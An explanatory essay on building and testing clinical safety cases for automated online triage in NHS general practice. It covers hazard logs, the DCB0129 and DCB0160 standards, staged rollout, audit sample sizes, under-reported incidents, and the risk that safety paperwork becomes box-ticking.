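A court considers a triage decision only after a patient has come to harm. To prevent that harm, a service has to check its pathway before launch and keep checking it afterwards. NHS services set out the results in a safety case, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

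Suppose a practice with 10,000 patients uses an online form, and a program turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. If the score is below 20, the program books a routine appointment within two weeks, and no clinician reads the request before the patient arrives. All other requests go into a queue for the duty GP. The practice receives about 1,000 requests a month, and the program books half of them. *GP Triage* (2026), a supplier's service description, advertises a similar tool that decides how urgent a request is and can book directly into a practice's system.

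### From a claim to evidence

A safety claim should be specific enough that findings could contradict it, and "the tool is safe" is too vague for that. The practice might instead claim that, among adults who fill in the form in English, fewer than 1 in 1,000 automatic bookings delay someone who needed same-day care. At 500 bookings a month, that limit allows up to six such delays a year. Someone has to decide whether six is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with the errors receptionists made before the tool was introduced, and the practice should record who decided and why.

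To support the claim, the practice could argue that the form sends dangerous complaints to the GP, that staff would find most of the remaining errors before the review deadline, and that they would notice if the program got worse. Each part needs its own evidence. A supplier's accuracy study can support the first part, but it can't show whether anyone at the practice reads the queue on a Friday evening. The evidence also applies only to the setting it came from. If the practice raises the cut-off from 20 to 30, or lets parents use the form for their children, it has to make the argument again for the new patients.

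Pathways often depend on several systems. NHS England's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) for eHub, an online consultation hub piloted around Folkestone, lists separate safety documents for the consultation tool, the inbox, the link that writes to patients' records and the email service. A request could get lost between two of these systems even if each worked as designed.

### The hazard log

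A hazard log lists what could go wrong and what the service will do about it. A short one for the invented practice might contain four entries.

| Hazard | Cause | Consequence | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with an emergency gets a routine appointment | The patient writes "tight on the stairs", and the program scores it as a muscle strain | A heart attack before the appointment | The program never books anyone who mentions chest or breathing symptoms, and the GP reads those requests within an hour | Emergencies that cause none of the listed symptoms |
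| Nobody reads the queue over a weekend | Requests arrive just before the practice closes at 6.30 p.m. on Friday | An infection worsens until Monday | The duty GP clears the queue before leaving, and an alarm phones the partner on call if any request remains | The partner misses the call |
| An urgent request doesn't reach staff | The program sends it to the inbox of a doctor who has left | Nobody phones the patient | The program phones reception unless someone acknowledges the request within 15 minutes, and staff send a test request every morning | Someone acknowledges the request but forgets to act |
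| A software update moves the score | A patient who would have scored 26 now scores 17 | Many patients wrongly get routine appointments at the same time | The supplier runs 500 old requests through the new version first, and the GP reads every booking for two weeks afterwards | A rare complaint that none of the 500 requests mentions |

NHS hazard logs also include a score for each risk. The log in the NHS Standards Directory's *111 Referral Standard* has columns for likelihood and consequence before and after the controls. Many organisations rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. A missed emergency might score 3 × 5, or 15, before the controls. Sending chest complaints to the GP makes a missed heart attack less likely but no less deadly, so the score might fall to 2 × 5, or 10.

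Multiplying a hazard's likelihood by its severity can rank a less serious hazard above one that could kill a patient. *Digital total triage* (2021), NHS England and NHS Improvement's summary of risks for practices introducing online triage, gives errors in triage algorithms its highest score, 15. It gives 9 to patients' anxiety about new ways of working and 5 to patients using the system in an emergency and not getting a response in time. These scores would make sense if the anxiety were fairly common and moderately serious (3 × 3) and the emergency rare and possibly fatal (1 × 5). But a practice that worked down the list by score would deal with the anxiety before the emergency. It would be better to separately consider every hazard that could kill a patient, whatever its score.

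Many of the controls in the same document are messages to patients, such as advice on what to do if they don't hear back in the expected time. That advice could help someone whose request is in an unread queue, but not someone the program has wrongly given a routine appointment, because that patient heard back within seconds.

The invented practice can't close its online form at 3 p.m. on Fridays because practices have to keep their online systems open throughout core hours. The GP contract also rules out a cap on online requests and requires phone and walk-in access until 6.30 p.m., according to NEL Training Hub's *Online Consultations Feedback and QA* (2025). The practice therefore has to pay someone to read online requests that arrive as late as 6.25 p.m.

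The fourth hazard has a well-known precedent in QRISK2, a calculator that GPs use to estimate the risk of heart disease. An error in how software matched medical codes gave some patients wrong scores. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues report in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that clinicians had to re-examine seven years' worth of patients. The invented practice could do the same only if it had stored the score and the software version with every booking.

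### DCB0129 and DCB0160

Two English standards cover this work. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. A maker can use one safety case for all its customers, but each customer has to assess its own use of the product, because the same software may send cases to a well-staffed queue in one practice and to an inbox that staff rarely check in another.

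The maker and the deploying organisation each need a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered health or care professional. Each officer reviews the risks and makes sure that someone manages them before launch. The maker's officer gives clinical sign-off for the product, and the deploying organisation's officer gives it for the product's use there.

The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England calls them mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" them. This generally means that a body must consider the standards and needs a good reason to depart from them. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

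NHS England planned to publish new standards by autumn 2026, according to its reply to a safety recommendation in HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*. That date looks optimistic because NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of the public consultation, and NHS England intends to publish a report on the responses that sets out how it will revise the standards.

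AI is one reason for the revision. *GP mythbuster 109*, advice from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England, tells practices that adopt AI to meet both standards. But NHS England accepts that the standards don't adequately address the risks of AI, and is still asking whether the implementation guidance should cover AI. A practice whose triage tool contains a language model therefore has to do the safety work without specific guidance on, for example, how many old requests to rerun after an update.

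It can also be unclear who should do the work for a GP practice. NHS England told HSSIB that the buyer of an online consultation system must apply DCB0160. This is usually the integrated care board, which plans and pays for NHS services in an area. But SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, warns practices about relying on boards for AI scribes (programs that draft notes from a consultation). It says many boards can't yet provide assurance consistently, and that practices remain responsible where a board doesn't. Before switching anything on, a practice should therefore get the name of the officer who will sign.

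### What the review step needs

If a practice lists "clinician review" as a control in its safety case, it has to describe the review in enough detail for someone to test it. DCB0160 requires the practice to identify hazards and control the risks, but doesn't specify who must review individual cases or how quickly. An item in the next table is part of the practice's DCB0160 assurance only if the practice lists it as a control.

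The NHS guidance *Digital total triage* fills some of the gaps, as does the American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), which suggests questions for doctors to ask before they adopt a tool.

| Item | In the invented pathway | Status and source |
|---|---|---|
| A named reviewer | The duty GP on the rota, with a named deputy | Proposal. The American Medical Association wants buyers to establish who reviews the outputs and acts on them |
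| A maximum time to review | One hour for chest or breathing symptoms, and the end of the day for other requests | Guidance. NHS England and NHS Improvement advise a "safe clinical threshold" but give no number |
| A response to a missed deadline | The deputy gets an alarm after 40 minutes, and reception phones the patient after an hour | Proposal that follows from the review deadline |
| A patient route to a human | Every booking message gives a phone number for staff who can ask the GP to look at the request | Required in part. The GP contract requires phone and walk-in access, and NHS England and NHS Improvement advise a route for patients who disagree with an automated decision |
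| A way to cancel actions already started | Staff can list every booking and message from one software version and reverse them | Proposal in England. The EU's AI Act will require that people can reverse the outputs of high-risk systems |
| A rule for suspending automation | One confirmed missed emergency, or two missed review deadlines in a week, puts a clinician back in front of every booking | Proposal. The AI Act will require a way to stop high-risk systems but sets no numbers |

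The contract lets patients reach the practice, but not necessarily a person who can change the result. If the receptionist can only see that the patient already has an appointment, the call may end there. The practice can test this by having someone phone about a made-up booking and say the pain is getting worse.

A booking counts as cancelled only once someone has also spoken to the patient and arranged the right care, so a text that goes unanswered is not enough.

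### Stages of testing

Testing can begin with silent running, in which the program scores real requests but nobody at the practice sees the scores and staff triage as before. In three months, the practice would collect about 3,000 scores, about 1,500 of them for requests that the program would have booked as routine. The practice can then compare the scores with the staff's decisions and with any hospital letters that arrived in the following weeks.

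Counting only the patients who came to harm would make the program look too safe. Suppose a patient with a kidney infection scores 15, which would mean a two-week wait. Because the program is running silently, its score doesn't affect her care, and a GP sees her the same day. She recovers, but the wait could have put her in hospital. The practice therefore has to count patients who needed prompt care, including those who got it.

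Silent running can't show how patients react to an automatic booking or whether urgent requests reach staff. The next stage is a second read, in which the program proposes each routine appointment and a GP approves it before the patient receives anything. During this stage, the practice can test the handover of urgent requests to staff and plant errors to measure how many the GP catches. It should also find out what happened to the patients whose grades the GP changed, because some of those changes will be unnecessary.

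In the third stage, limited autonomy, the program books without approval, but only for a narrow group. The practice might start with adults who want a repeat blood pressure check, from Monday to Thursday, and have a GP read each booking the next morning. If that goes well, the practice can add another complaint or another day, preferably one at a time so that staff can tell which change caused a new problem. DERM's staged introduction follows a similar order.

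Once the program books a wider group and nobody reads every booking, the practice needs a random audit of the low-risk stream, the requests that the program classifies as safe to book. A clinician reads a random sample the next working day, early enough to help most patients in it. If the clinician picked the bookings that looked worrying, they would probably find more errors per hour, but the practice couldn't use the result to estimate how often the program is wrong. The practice can do both kinds of review if it counts the errors from each separately.

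### What a clean record proves

Suppose the practice follows 3,000 automatic bookings until it knows what happened to every patient, and finds no missed emergency. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 independent cases is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0998 per cent, or about 1 in 1,000. The practice can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the program misses no more than about 1 emergency in 1,000 bookings. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

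At 500 bookings a month, collecting this evidence takes six months. If the practice finds a single miss, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 630, and the practice can no longer support its original claim without following more cases. An update halfway through would leave only 1,500 cases for the new version and an upper limit of 1 in 500.

Losing touch with even a few patients during follow-up can make a pathway look safer than it is. If the practice couldn't reach 60 of the 3,000 patients in the sample and three of those 60 had a missed emergency, the miss rate would be 1 in 1,000, even though staff had recorded none. People who die or go into hospital may be among the hardest to reach, so the practice can't assume that patients it hasn't heard from have recovered.

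The same arithmetic shows how little a small audit can detect. Suppose a service audits 50 cases a month, whether routine bookings like these or discharges like DERM's, and the true miss rate is 0.5 per cent. The chance that a month's audit contains no misses is

0.995⁵⁰ = 0.78.

The auditor therefore finds no missed emergencies in about 78 per cent of months, even though the program misses five times as many as the practice's claim allows. At 500 bookings a month, it misses two or three emergencies a month. The auditor takes four and a half months on average to find one, by which time there have been about 11. If the auditor recognises only 60 per cent of the misses in the sample, the share of months with no findings rises to 86 per cent.

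To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss in a month, the auditor would need to check about 600 cases, more than the practice books automatically. Twelve practices using the same version could reach 600 by combining audits of 50 each. The combined audit would be good at detecting a fault in the software they share but poor at detecting an unread inbox at one practice, so each practice still has to test its own handover.

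These numbers also help to set the rule for suspension. If the miss rate is 1 in 1,000, a monthly audit of 50 finds a miss in about 5 per cent of months. If the rate is 5 in 1,000, it finds one in 22 per cent. A practice that returns to a second read after a single confirmed miss would therefore suspend the program only about once in 20 months when the program is meeting its target, which seems acceptable. Waiting for a second miss in the same month would be a poor rule, because even at the higher rate the audit finds two or more misses in fewer than 3 per cent of months.

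### Monitoring each group of patients

A result for all 3,000 bookings may provide almost no information about a small group. If 150 of the patients needed help with English and none had a missed emergency, the miss rate in that group could still be as high as 1 in 50. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 1,000, the practice would need 3,000 such patients with no missed emergencies. Most practices would have to combine data with others over several years to reach that number.

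Until then, the practice can track more frequent events, such as patients ringing back about an automatic booking or going to an emergency department before the appointment. The auditor could use a difference between groups to decide where to read more cases, though it wouldn't prove that the program was at fault. The American Medical Association's guide treats a supplier's claim of "no notable biases" as a warning sign if it isn't backed by performance data for each group.

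Monitoring also has to include people who never submit the form. HSSIB found that patients can come to harm because their circumstances prevent them from using an online tool. These patients have no score, so an audit of bookings won't include them. *Digital total triage* advises the bodies that buy these tools to agree with suppliers on how to report drop-out rates. If 5 per cent of people abandon the English form and 20 per cent abandon a translated one, the practice has found a problem even if no harm has been reported.

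English safety assessments don't yet have to cover this explicitly. Participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups named digital inclusion among the gaps in the standards, and the consultation included a question on whether to make accessibility mandatory in each assessment.

### Incidents that nobody reports

HSSIB found that practices under-report incidents, so three months without a report is weak evidence of safety. A service can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing two sources. Suppose staff report 6 wrongly booked patients in a year and a search of hospital letters finds 10, with 3 patients in both lists. The search found 3 of the 6 cases that staff reported, so it probably found about half of all cases. That suggests a total of around 20, of which the practice has found 13. The true number is probably higher, because the most serious cases are the most likely to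 appear in both lists.

Staff may also report more if the software makes it easy. For example, when a GP changes an automatic booking, one extra click could record the reason and send the case to the supplier. The supplier could then compare it with cases from other practices.

National monitoring is limited. Oskrochi and colleagues note that no central body tracks compliance with the two standards. HSSIB recommended that NHS England evaluate the safety risks of online consultation tools. NHS England replied that it saw the value of an evaluation but had no funding to do one itself, and that it would explore other ways to get one done.

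### The cost for a small practice

A hospital trust can spread the cost of a safety officer over many tools, though even trusts seem stretched. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a follow-up study by the same research group, which found that trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time officers. Oskrochi and colleagues counted an average of 107 tools per trust. At these averages, each full-time officer would cover about 80 tools, with less than three working days a year for each. Most officers also have other duties. Both surveys left out general practice, where the position may well be worse.

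SSLMCs considers it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own officer. It lists practitioner-level training at £475, with few places. The fee is small compared with the time that auditing and follow-up take. If reading a booking takes five minutes, auditing 50 a month takes about four hours. If checking an outcome takes two minutes, following 3,000 patients takes 100 hours. The five- and two-minute figures are guesses. A practice that adopted the tool to save GPs' time has to subtract these hours from the saving.

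Practices could share some of this work. North East London ICB's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* describes a company that charges each practice £100 to collect its hazard logs for AI scribes with those of other practices and tell it about additional risks. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes that commissioners give practices access to clinical safety experts. Shared experts could test each update and maintain a common list of hazards, but someone at each practice still has to establish who reads its queue on Friday.

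A small practice could also keep the tool but give up the automatic bookings. If showing that those bookings are safe takes more time than a GP would spend reading the routine requests, reading them is both quicker and safer.

### When the paperwork replaces the safety

A safety case can reassure people without making anyone safer. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger and become a box-ticking exercise, because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

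The same could happen with a triage tool. The people who write its safety case usually want to launch it, and the standards prescribe a process without setting a minimum accuracy, so a tool can meet them even if its accuracy is unknown. The AI triage feature of Patchs meets DCB0129, according to ISRCTN. Yet Veeva's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*, the registry entry for a four-year study of that tool, states that nobody knows how accurate AI triage in the NHS is or whether it treats all patients fairly. Similarly, NHS England told HSSIB that it had reviewed how one online consultation tool passed assurance and found the process robust under current procedures, but that finding doesn't establish whether patients were safe.

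Surveys of compliance can't show whether tools are safe either. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among the tools with usable data, 17.3 per cent had safety case reports under both standards and 70.1 per cent had no documented assurance. The study counted documents, so it doesn't show how many of the undocumented tools are dangerous or how many of the documented ones are safe. Its conclusion that more than 10,000 tools lack assurance seems to be an extrapolation, since organisations gave enough data to calculate full assurance for only 9,292.

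Dropping the documents would still be a mistake. A hospital that has never listed its hazards has probably not tested its controls either, and after an incident it may not know which patients to call back. All 11 of NHS England's focus groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, although the participants included makers and safety officers, some of whom earn their living from this work. BMJ Group reports that the researchers want the Care Quality Commission to regulate compliance. This would help if inspectors tested the controls, but could make matters worse if they only checked that each practice had a file.

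NHS England's new assessment form for digital products has fewer questions for suppliers. It also no longer requires the named safety officer to have taken the training that NHS Digital provided, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026). The shorter form may be an improvement if suppliers spend the time saved on testing. Dropping the training requirement is harder to defend unless something replaces it, because an officer who can't spot a weak argument may sign off on an unsafe product.

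The practice can make its safety case harder to fake by recording a test, a date and a result for each control. For example, if one control in the hazard log is that the duty GP clears the queue before leaving on Friday, someone can submit a made-up urgent request at 6.20 p.m. that day and check whether anyone calls back.
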